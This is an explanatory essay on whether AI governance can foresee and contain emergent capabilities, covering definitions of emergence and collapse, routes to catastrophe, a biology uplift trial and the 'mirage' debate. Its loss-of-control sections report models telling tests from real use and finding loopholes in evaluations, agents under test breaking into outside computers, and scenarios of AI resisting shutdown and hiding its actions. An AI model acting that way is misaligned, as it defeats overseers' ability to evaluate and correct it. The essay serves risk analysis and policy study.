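# Can AI governance foresee and contain emergent capabilities that threaten civilisation?

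## What is an emergent capability, and what would it mean to govern one?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text, answer questions and operate computers sometimes turn out to have abilities that their makers did not aim for, or did not expect for years. Most of these abilities are harmless and many are useful, but a few are worrying. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper on the most capable models, gives the examples of helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control. People disagree about whether any such ability could help to bring down a civilisation. If one could, governance would have to ensure that somebody noticed it early and stopped it. *Advanced AI Governance* defines AI governance as the norms, policies, laws, processes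 and institutions that affect how people develop and use AI. The term covers both acts of parliament and a company's internal rules about when to halt a training run.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far, so which models count changes as better ones are built. It is a neural network, a very large mathematical function made of simple units arranged in layers. Adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, set how strongly one unit acts on the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of such a model as a series of stages that overlap in practice.

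Developers begin by collecting and cleaning an enormous amount of data, much of it from the internet. The next stage is pre-training, in which a language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The developers score the result with the loss, which for one token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.5, the loss is about 0.7; if p was 0.01, it is about 4.6. An algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, repeating this with new batches of text for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) is the model's training compute.

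Pre-training yields a "base model", which is good at continuing text but not yet a good assistant. In post-training, developers show it worked examples and reward answers that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that pass a check for correctness. They also train many current models to write out intermediate steps of reasoning before they answer, which takes more computing power at the time of use. Finally, engineers add other software, or "scaffolding", that gives the model a memory, a web browser or control of a computer, and lets it plan, act, look at the result and plan again. A model that runs in such a loop is an AI agent. Bengio and colleagues note that recent gains have come more and more from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, and less from size alone. A system can therefore gain abilities without anybody pre-training a new model.

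The pre-training objective is to lower the loss, and it does not specify which abilities a network should learn. A network that represents some chemistry will predict the next token of a chemistry textbook better than one that does not, and the same goes for law, Farsi or the rules of arithmetic, so training favours whatever internal machinery helps. Developers choose this objective because they can compute it on almost any text. To train for abilities one by one, they would need a definition, a body of data and a score for each, and nobody could write a full list for a general-purpose system. Bengio and colleagues write that the mathematical objective often captures only part of what developers intend, and that developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge. CFG's *Unexpected capabilities*, an article from a European think tank, describes such models as "grown, not built".

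Developers have some control over which capabilities a model acquires. They choose the training data, and researchers have kept models from acquiring dangerous biological knowledge by filtering it out before training. In post-training, companies deliberately develop skill at coding and mathematics. But they find it hard to develop one ability without also developing related ones. A model that is good at writing and debugging code has many of the skills needed to find exploitable flaws in other people's code. *Frontier AI Regulation* already noted this connection in a footnote.

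### Two senses of "emergent"

The common scientific definition comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*: an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Adding three-digit numbers is the stock example. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, describe how the GPT-3 family of language models did on it. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Wei and colleagues place the start of the jump at roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute. Over the same range the overall loss fell smoothly, as developers had learned to expect. Ganguli and colleagues explain the combination by comparing it to weather. A single task is a tiny slice of everything a model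 does, and a slice can swing about while the average moves steadily, much as a day's weather is harder to predict than a season's. (Some researchers reply that all-or-nothing scoring produces the jumps and that finer measures show steady growth, an objection that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates.)

Policy writers usually use "emergent" more loosely, to mean an ability that a system's makers did not aim for or did not expect, regardless of its scaling curve. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early source of this usage, defines emergence as behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". *Frontier AI Regulation* turns this into an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", in which dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release.

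An ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not the other. It might jump sharply on a graph, as someone had predicted. It might also improve smoothly and still surprise everyone, because nobody was measuring it or because users found a way to draw it out after release. Drawing out a model's best performance, through better prompts, tools, further training or more running time, is called elicitation, and it causes many surprises that have nothing to do with the model's size. *Frontier AI Regulation* notes that users have repeatedly elicited more from models than developers expected.

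Policy arguments often conflate the different senses of "emergent". *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes emergent capabilities as unpredictable jumps and infers that they are hard to protect against. The inference is reasonable, but the conclusion does not depend on the jumps. Even if every capability improved smoothly on the right measure, a regulator would still have to know which measure that was and be tracking it.

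The scientific sense is the right one for asking whether anyone can predict a large model's capabilities from those of smaller models. The broader sense is more useful for governance. In that sense, an emergent capability is one that is absent or negligible in earlier or smaller systems, appears in later ones, and was either unexpected or not a specific aim of training.

### What counts as a collapse

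In archaeology, Tainter (1988), in *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, defines collapse as a political process, "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". Complexity here includes social ranks, specialised occupations, central control, trade and the flow of information between a centre and its periphery. To count as collapse, the loss must take no more than a few decades; slower or milder losses are decline. The society must also have been at that level, or developing toward it, for more than one or two generations. Charlemagne's empire does not meet this second condition, so Tainter calls it an unsuccessful attempt at empire building.

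This definition does not explain why collapse is bad. UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* gives the example of the colonial empires that broke up in the mid-twentieth century. If collapse means that hierarchies flatten and systems of government break apart, these empires collapsed, but most people would celebrate that. The UBC researchers propose instead that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet its people's basic needs. The two views are closer than they look, because Tainter also describes the structure that provides services losing capability or disappearing, in a line quoted in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collapse*.

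Neither definition specifies a death toll. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is a better guide for that, and its terms apply whatever the cause, although they were written for climate research. It defines societal collapse as political fragmentation or state failure together with a fairly rapid, enduring and significant loss of capital and of the system's identity, which can greatly increase death and illness. It separately defines "global decimation risk" as the probability of losing at least 10% of the world's population along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. For "global catastrophic risk", the threshold is 25%. With a world population of about eight billion, these thresholds correspond to 800 million and two billion deaths. Kemp and colleagues acknowledge that they are partly arbitrary, with 10% meant as a loss that has precedent and 25% as one that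 does not.

A workable definition of civilisational collapse, drawn from all of these, is a rapid, lasting and widespread loss of population, of political order, and of the systems that supply food, energy, health and security. Collapse differs from extinction because it leaves survivors, who may or may not rebuild. It also differs from a large disaster such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which killed millions of people. Governments, hospitals and food supplies mostly kept working during the pandemic, despite great strain, and these institutions dealt with the damage.

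However, collapse has not always been a misfortune for ordinary people. According to the publisher's summary of Kemp's later book, *Goliath's Curse*, past collapses often turned out better for the general population than for the richest 1%. But he expects a collapse of today's global system to be long-lasting and more dire than any before it. That seems plausible, if only because far fewer people now could feed themselves once trade and government failed.

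### Foreseeing, detecting, neutralising

Governing a dangerous capability requires foreseeing it, detecting it once a model has it, and neutralising it. An institution can be good at one of these tasks and very bad at another.

Foreseeing happens before the model exists, through forecasts, extrapolation from smaller models, and threat modelling, which means working out step by step how an ability could lead to harm. Detecting starts once there is a model to examine. The main tool is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Its value depends heavily on elicitation, because a weak attempt to draw out an ability may miss it. Neutralising means keeping the ability from doing damage. Developers can train the model to refuse, restrict who may use it, guard its weights against theft, or shut it down. Others can harden the targets,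 for instance by repairing the software that a hacking model would attack. Bengio and colleagues divide risk management similarly, into identification, analysis and evaluation, and mitigation, with a fourth component, risk governance, supporting the rest.

Success at one task does not guarantee success at the next. Forecasters might correctly predict which ability will emerge and in what year, but a test might still miss it. A test might also find the ability after the developer has published the model's weights, when nobody can recall the copies. To link detection to action, companies and regulators use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, set in advance, that require stronger safeguards or a halt.

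Detection also depends on foresight, since evaluators mostly test for what someone has already thought of. Developers usually supplement these tests by releasing the model and seeing what people do with it. CFG quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that a developer has to put a model in front of a million people before discovering some of what it can do. This is a fair description of how companies have learned about their models, but it is an unacceptable way to detect an ability that could contribute to a collapse, because a million people would have the ability before anyone knew about it.

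### Surprise in timing and surprise in kind

Foresight can fail in two ways. One is a surprise in timing, when an ability of a foreseen kind arrives earlier or stronger than people forecast. For example, *Emergence* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, seemed to have abilities that some people had thought were a decade away or impossible. This is an anecdote rather than a record of forecasts, but the field had foreseen machines that converse fluently since its beginnings, and most of the doubters were wrong about when they would arrive.

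A surprise in kind is an ability that nobody had listed or was testing for. Ganguli and colleagues argue that whole areas of a model's competence can stay unknown until someone happens to supply an input that reveals them. Their example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on a fine-tuned version of GPT-3. Players found inputs that made the game discuss any topic, which gave them unintended access to everything GPT-3 could do. This is a mild case, and it would surprise only people who thought of the product as a game, but anyone who tested it as a game would not have checked for most of its abilities.

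Developers can prepare for a capability that arrives earlier than forecast by building safeguards well before the forecast date, repeating tests at short intervals, and setting thresholds far enough below the dangerous level to leave time to act. None of this helps with a capability that nobody has identified, since nobody can set a threshold for it. Guarding against unidentified capabilities requires open-ended probing by people with no fixed checklist, release to small groups before large ones, monitoring of real use, channels for reporting incidents, and the power to restrict a model quickly without first having to prove which capability is at fault. *Frontier AI Regulation* similarly argues that safeguards on released models should have the potential to address unknown dangerous capabilities as well as known ones. A government that spends its whole budget on better forecasts will be better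 prepared for when known capabilities arrive, but will have little protection against those nobody has foreseen.

The boundary between a surprise in timing and a surprise in kind depends on how specific the list is. "Hacking" has been on the list since at least 2023, so a model that hacks unexpectedly well is a surprise in timing. An attack method no human had conceived would be a surprise in kind, even though it is also hacking.

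### Control before harm and liability after it

Ex ante control means rules and measures that apply before harm occurs, even if the capability already exists. A rule that keeps a finished model off the market is still ex ante if the model has not yet harmed anyone. *Frontier AI Regulation* argues for intervention during development, at release and afterwards, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release. The approval regime in *Certified Safe* is another example of ex ante control.

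The alternative is liability, a legal duty to pay for damage after the event. Courts can judge what happened instead of predicting what might, and a company that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to take precautions that no regulator would have thought of. CFG counts liability regimes among the tools that should supplement testing. But the law on AI liability is unsettled. Bengio and colleagues observe that victims may find it hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

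Even if courts solved all of this, liability would still fail for a collapse, because a company cannot pay more than its total assets. If an accident has probability p and would do harm H, the expected cost to society is p × H. If the company's assets, W, are smaller than H, its own expected cost is at most p × W. For a company worth $1 trillion and a one in a thousand chance of $100 trillion in harm, society's expected loss is $100 billion and the company's is $1 billion. The threat of damages therefore gives the company no reason to spend more than $1 billion on removing the risk. Compulsory insurance only raises this limit to the insurer's assets.

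Liability is also meant to compensate victims, but it would do that less well than it deters. Compensation requires living claimants, a court that can enforce its judgments, and money that still has value, and a collapse by definition destroys much of that.

The drawback of ex ante control is that it obliges governments to act on thin evidence. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma", because acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. With most products, a government can tighten the rules after the first injuries, but it cannot count on that chance when the first conclusive evidence might be the collapse of civilisation. This is the main reason for the interest in anticipatory governance, a school of thought that would govern a technology while it is still developing, with rules designed to be revised.

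## How could an AI capability bring about the collapse of a civilisation?

An AI model's ability causes harm only when a person or a system uses it, and even a successful attack usually falls far short of collapse. Several further events would all have to happen before a model's ability to explain virology left a society unable to feed its people. Writers on the subject mostly discuss four routes to collapse: help with making a pandemic agent, automated attacks on infrastructure and finance, AI systems acting outside human control, and a slow loss of human influence over the economy and the state.

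Suppose a route to collapse has n steps, and step i succeeds with probability pᵢ given that the earlier ones succeeded. All n steps then succeed with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Five steps at 50% each give about 3%, and five at 90% give about 59%. Sceptics are right that a long chain of doubtful steps will probably fail somewhere. But the calculation is easy to misuse, because one ability can make several steps more likely to succeed. For example, a system that plans an attack well may also be good at persuading people to help. Attempts can also be repeated, and twenty independent attempts with a 3% chance each give about a 46% chance of at least one success.

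### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The conventional picture of an AI catastrophe is a single event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) wipes out humanity or permanently limits its potential. Under her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms that people usually discuss as ethical or social problems build up until together they pass a critical threshold. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives a similar account, in which disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers the catastrophe.

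On the accumulative account, damage builds up slowly, but the final collapse could still be fast. A country that survives a financial panic in one decade might collapse under a similar one later, after years of fraud, lost trust and neglected skills. This is a problem for governance based on capability thresholds, because the collapse could happen without any single model crossing one.

### Help with making a pandemic agent

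This route leads to collapse only if a model has the relevant knowledge and gives it to someone who wants to cause mass death. That person must turn the advice into laboratory skill, obtain materials and equipment, and produce an agent that spreads and kills. Vaccines, treatment and isolation must then fail to contain it. Illness and fear must keep enough people away from work for long enough that food supplies, power and public order break down and do not recover. COVID-19 fell far short of causing such a breakdown, and its death toll was far below the 800 million that Kemp and colleagues use as the threshold for "global decimation".

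Bengio and colleagues find that general-purpose AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The developers did not show that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains difficult to judge how much material barriers still hold novices back.

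In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) used a randomised controlled trial to test whether AI advice improves novices' performance in the laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests. Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique, and the assessors did not know who had used AI.

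Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference chance could easily explain (P = 0.759). The AI group did better on some lesser measures. On one core task, cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have been anything from a modest hindrance to a large help. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

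The main result is less reassuring than it looks. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial lost most of its power to detect a difference. They calculated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them.

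The trial does not measure what later models can do, or what people more practised at using them could achieve. A trained biologist would also have a better chance than a novice of spotting a model's mistakes. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case. However, a real attempt would be harder in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate, partly simplified tasks. The trial suggests that practical skill was still a serious barrier for novices in mid-2025, but it does not show how long that barrier will last.

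### Attacks on infrastructure and finance

For a cyberattack to cause collapse, a model must find flaws in the software that runs power, water, hospitals or payments, and turn them into working attacks. Somebody must direct the model at those systems, and the operators must fail to block the attack or repair the flaws in time. The resulting outages must then spread to other systems and outlast people's stocks of food, fuel and medicine.

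The evidence for the first steps is good. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and they report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. Their evidence predates Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that brought a sharp rise in AI hacking ability in 2026. They leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

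Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who doubt most AI catastrophe scenarios, tend to think AI will help defenders more than attackers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they point out that automated tools have been finding software flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Those tools were free to everyone, and defenders benefited because they had deeper access to their own systems. They concede that earlier transitions were painful. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies. Some of these are among the targets that matter most for collapse. A technology company can often repair its software within days, whereas a utility may run old equipment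 that it cannot easily take out of service.

The spread of failures from one system to the next is much more speculative. In a simple model, each system that fails brings down r others on average. If r is below 1, a single failure leads to 1/(1 − r) failures in total, which is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or above, the failures can continue until few systems remain. Water pumps need electricity, power stations need fuel and communications, and nearly everyone needs payments, so r is not zero, but any figure for a whole economy under deliberate attack is a guess. Shared software raises r. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall the worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s and see the same weakness wherever many applications depend on one AI model.

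Automated high-frequency trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. The crash is a small precedent for how automation can make a failure unfold faster than people can react. Regulators could still respond, though, and introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. A civilisation would collapse only if the damage lasted for months and reached many countries at once, because otherwise the places that still worked could send help.

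### AI systems outside human control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A system would need to be able to plan over long periods, acquire money or computing power, and resist shutdown. It would also have to be misaligned, meaning that it acts against the intentions of its developers or users, or someone would have to set it loose deliberately. People would then have to miss the problem or fail to stop it. Even then, civilisation might not collapse, because a system that nobody can switch off might do little harm. To cause a collapse, it would have to disable the systems people depend on to live, or take power over people.

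Bengio and colleagues judge that current systems lack the capabilities to cause such a collapse but are improving in relevant areas. They drew on evidence published before December 2025, which predates the 2026 incidents in which AI agents under test broke into outside organisations' computers. They also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in evaluations.

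That last observation weakens an argument in *AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary caution to weed out misaligned systems, because a system has to perform reliably in minor roles before anyone gives it major ones. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would never be put in charge of a factory. This screening works well against systems that blunder openly, but less well against those that behave differently when they detect a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and note that defenders can inspect a system's internals and use other AI to catch it.

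The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that control of this kind suits systems near human level. The group thinks that within two to ten years AI will begin recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little human work. After that, it argues, relying on ordinary security would be like using a good password against a national intelligence agency. The disagreement is mostly about how capable these systems will become, so the strength of the reply depends on the group's forecast.

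### RAND's test of extinction

In 2025 a team at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study of whether AI could kill every human being. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute this with scenarios involving nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. The team did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

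The hypothesis held for nuclear war, because the team expects that some people would live through the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. Pandemics were a plausible extinction threat, though causing extinction this way would be difficult. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species, so an AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

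Vermeer concludes that extinction is possible but would be immensely hard to bring about, and that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help it, hide what it was doing, and keep operating after human society had stopped supporting it.

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such risks, objects in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI could take control first and kill people later, at its own pace. It cites the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 of the country's 9 million people, or about 0.01%. The general point is sound, since conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. But the ratio is misleading, because a German army had already invaded, and an AI would need some equivalent of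 that army. One commenter on the piece defends RAND on the grounds that it deliberately chose a narrow question.

Collapse requires far less than extinction, and Vermeer's team explicitly excluded it from their study as too mild. The nuclear war that falls short of RAND's threshold for extinction would still count as the collapse of a civilisation by almost any definition. To cause a collapse, an AI would not have to keep operating without human support, and it would not need a goal of its own if a government or a terrorist group supplied one. It would still need control over physical systems, whoever was behind the attack.

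### Slow loss of influence over the economy and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that present trends and incentives would be enough to cause a catastrophe by eroding human influence over the systems that run society, even without a sudden leap in AI ability or an openly hostile machine. Its argument is that governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives people leverage beyond their votes. If AI did most of that work better and more cheaply, companies that kept humans in charge would lose ground to those that did not, and a state that drew its revenue from automated firms would have less reason to look after its citizens.

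For this to happen, AI must outperform people across most of the economy, and organisations must adopt it even where that gives people less say. Voters and governments must also fail to protect people's position while they still can. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes the end result, in which widespread use of AI pushes people out of economically viable jobs until they cannot afford to survive. That last step depends on politics as much as on technology, because a heavily automated economy might well produce more than enough for everyone, and people would go hungry only if its owners and governments did not share the output.

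A society that sidelined its people might not count as having collapsed. Tainter's definition requires a rapid loss of complexity, and such a society might grow more complex. It would count under the UBC researchers' definition once it could no longer meet people's basic needs. Sidelining people could also lead to collapse in the way Kasirzadeh describes, if they had lost the skills and authority to respond when some other shock arrived.

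So far there is little sign of the economic part of the gradual argument. Bengio and colleagues report no effect on overall employment, though demand for early-career workers has weakened in some occupations exposed to AI, such as writing. They also find early evidence that reliance on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people trust its output too readily. The gradual argument is a long extrapolation from these small effects. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of both Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios, identifies an assumption common to such accounts, that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If progress stalled, or an early crisis provoked a political reaction, that loss of power might stop.

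### The normal-technology objection

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. Their main argument is that its large effects are likely to take decades, because new methods have to become products and organisations then have to rearrange their work around them. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings and production lines. Uses where errors are dangerous spread even more slowly. An AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and experiences like this make institutions cautious. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

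The AI Futures Project answers that the boldest adopters set the pace. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis tool, but in a study the group cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, often without institutional approval. The group considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters. Both sets of figures can be true, since many people may use a tool for only a few minutes a week. Hours of use are the better measure for judging whether AI will replace workers, but a single session would be enough to contribute to a reckless decision by an official or a general. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, which leaves a considerable gap in what it can show about collapse.

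Slow adoption also gives no protection against deliberate attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in their later essay that an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm, so the risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. They therefore propose strengthening the targets, screening orders for synthetic biological material and tracking access to dangerous substances. Their optimism about pandemics and cyberattacks depends on governments doing this work, which Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have neglected.

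Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as non-speculative. It adds that in March 2020 some people thought a global pandemic too uncertain to prepare for. That example is selective, as the group partly acknowledges by mentioning the comet scare of 1910. Still, uncertainty about whether a risk is zero is no reason to treat it as zero, and the asteroid case supports this, because astronomers kept measuring. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to act, by funding research on AI risks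 and building resilience, the capacity to withstand shocks and recover. Their later clarification, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warns against "the false comfort of prediction", so they do not use "normal" to mean foreseeable.

### Which links have evidence behind them

Researchers know most about the early links in the chain, because they can test what a model knows or does without hurting anyone. They have found that models can supply expert-level biological information and find flaws in real software, and they have observed models telling tests from real use. Investigators have also documented criminals and states using AI for hacking. The evidence on whether biological advice gives people practical skill comes from one careful experiment, the Hong trial, which used models from 2025 and had too few successes for a firm conclusion.

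The later links are mostly conjecture. They include an engineered epidemic that defeats every public health response, failures that spread through a whole economy faster than crews can repair them, an AI that holds out against determined efforts to shut it down, and governments that abandon people they no longer need. Nobody can run an experiment to settle whether these would happen, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that evidence about future capabilities relies on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory. This does not make collapse unlikely, but it does make any precise probability of it largely a judgement about these last steps. Many of the open questions about these steps concern society more than AI, such as how long a hospital can run without the grid or how many weeks of food a city holds. Governments could measure these limits, and extend them, without first settling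 how capable AI will become.

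## Do new capabilities really appear without warning?

A dangerous ability is easier to guard against if somebody knows it is coming. The obvious way to predict one is to extrapolate from smaller models, which are cheap to train and can do less harm. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how well this works, partly because they score abilities and define "emergence" differently.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

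Loss, the average penalty for predicting the next token badly, extrapolates well. It falls roughly as L = (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is a small negative number. Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by the same factor, about 0.93 if α is −0.1. Ganguli and colleagues report that such trends hold over several orders of magnitude, provided that parameters, data and compute grow together. They think this encourages investment, because a company can calculate what it must spend to reach a given loss. The resulting model's capabilities cannot be calculated in the same way.

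The usual example of an ability that did not follow the smooth trend is three-digit addition, which GPT-3 models suddenly managed at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is more instructive because it misled experts. Given one worked example in the prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance, even with 175 billion parameters and about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be at fault, and proposed training a different kind of model. But as Wei and colleagues recount, more scale was enough. Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design, clearly beat chance with 540 billion parameters and about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could have told from the flat curve alone whether the ability would never appear or would appear with eight times the compute.

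Wei and colleagues also warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better data can lower it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, DeepMind's Chinchilla did much better than chance with 70 billion parameters. Its predecessor Gopher, trained with similar compute, needed 280 billion. A rule that used parameter counts to decide which models to test could easily have missed Chinchilla.

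### How the choice of measure can create a jump

The main objection to this comes from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), who argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps result from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p⁵. As the loss falls smoothly, p rises smoothly, but p⁵ stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

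| Chance of getting each token right | Average number wrong out of 5 | All 5 right | All 50 right, in a longer task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% | almost 0% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 33% | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

Researchers who count wrong tokens see steady progress down the second column, while those who give credit only for a perfect answer see an ability appear between the first row and the third, even though the models and their outputs are the same. A short test exaggerates the effect. At p = 0.25, a model gets about one five-token answer in a thousand right, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions.

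Multiple-choice tests can also produce a jump, because the model scores a point only if it gives the correct option the highest probability. If the strongest wrong option has a probability of 28% and the correct one rises from 27% to 29%, the score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, would barely change.

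Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how ability is measured, using GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they counted wrong tokens instead of perfect answers, the jumps became steady improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but generated many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, they found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple-choice grade. They also deliberately created an apparent jump in simple image networks, whose errors fell smoothly with size, by counting only reconstructions with an error below a chosen cut-off.

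Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that worries about unpredictable emergent capabilities could perhaps be set aside. The paper is more careful, and states that it should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. The team could not query some of the models with claimed jumps, including PaLM, because they were private. Wei and colleagues had also anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving while accuracy was still close to chance, but they noted that this did not explain the jump in accuracy or predict the scale at which it would occur.

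### What a regulator should measure

The objection matters more to a scientist than to a regulator. Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper, replied in Quanta Magazine that for abilities like arithmetic, the right answer is all that matters. Many harms also depend on getting the whole task right. A program that carries out nine of the ten steps of a break-in has not broken in, so exact-match scoring reflects the damage better than a count of correct steps. The last column of the table shows that raising reliability per step from 95% to 99%, which might look like a minor improvement on a chart, raises success at a 50-step task from 8% to 61%.

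The objection is still useful to regulators, because if they track success on each step as well as on the whole task, they can see a dangerous ability approaching while the overall score is near zero. This matters most where an attacker can try many times. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success, an attacker who makes thirty independent attempts has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, so the danger would arrive well before the overall score looked impressive.

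To use this in practice, evaluators have to know the steps and be able to score them separately. They also need to know how errors are related, and Schaeffer and colleagues admit that their assumption that errors are independent is false even for arithmetic. In a long computer task, an agent may notice and correct a mistake, or make an early one that ruins everything after it. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper does not explain how to predict which measures will jump or when, so in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

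### Jumps that survive a better measure

Later work suggests that the way tasks are scored does not explain every jump. In the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), Berti and colleagues list tasks on which performance still jumps when it is measured differently, including modular arithmetic and translation between French and English. They also criticise the score that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps. This score divides the range of a set of results by the median step between them. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the range is 85 points and the median step is 10, which gives 8.5. That is below the cut-off for emergence, though most people would call the last step a jump.

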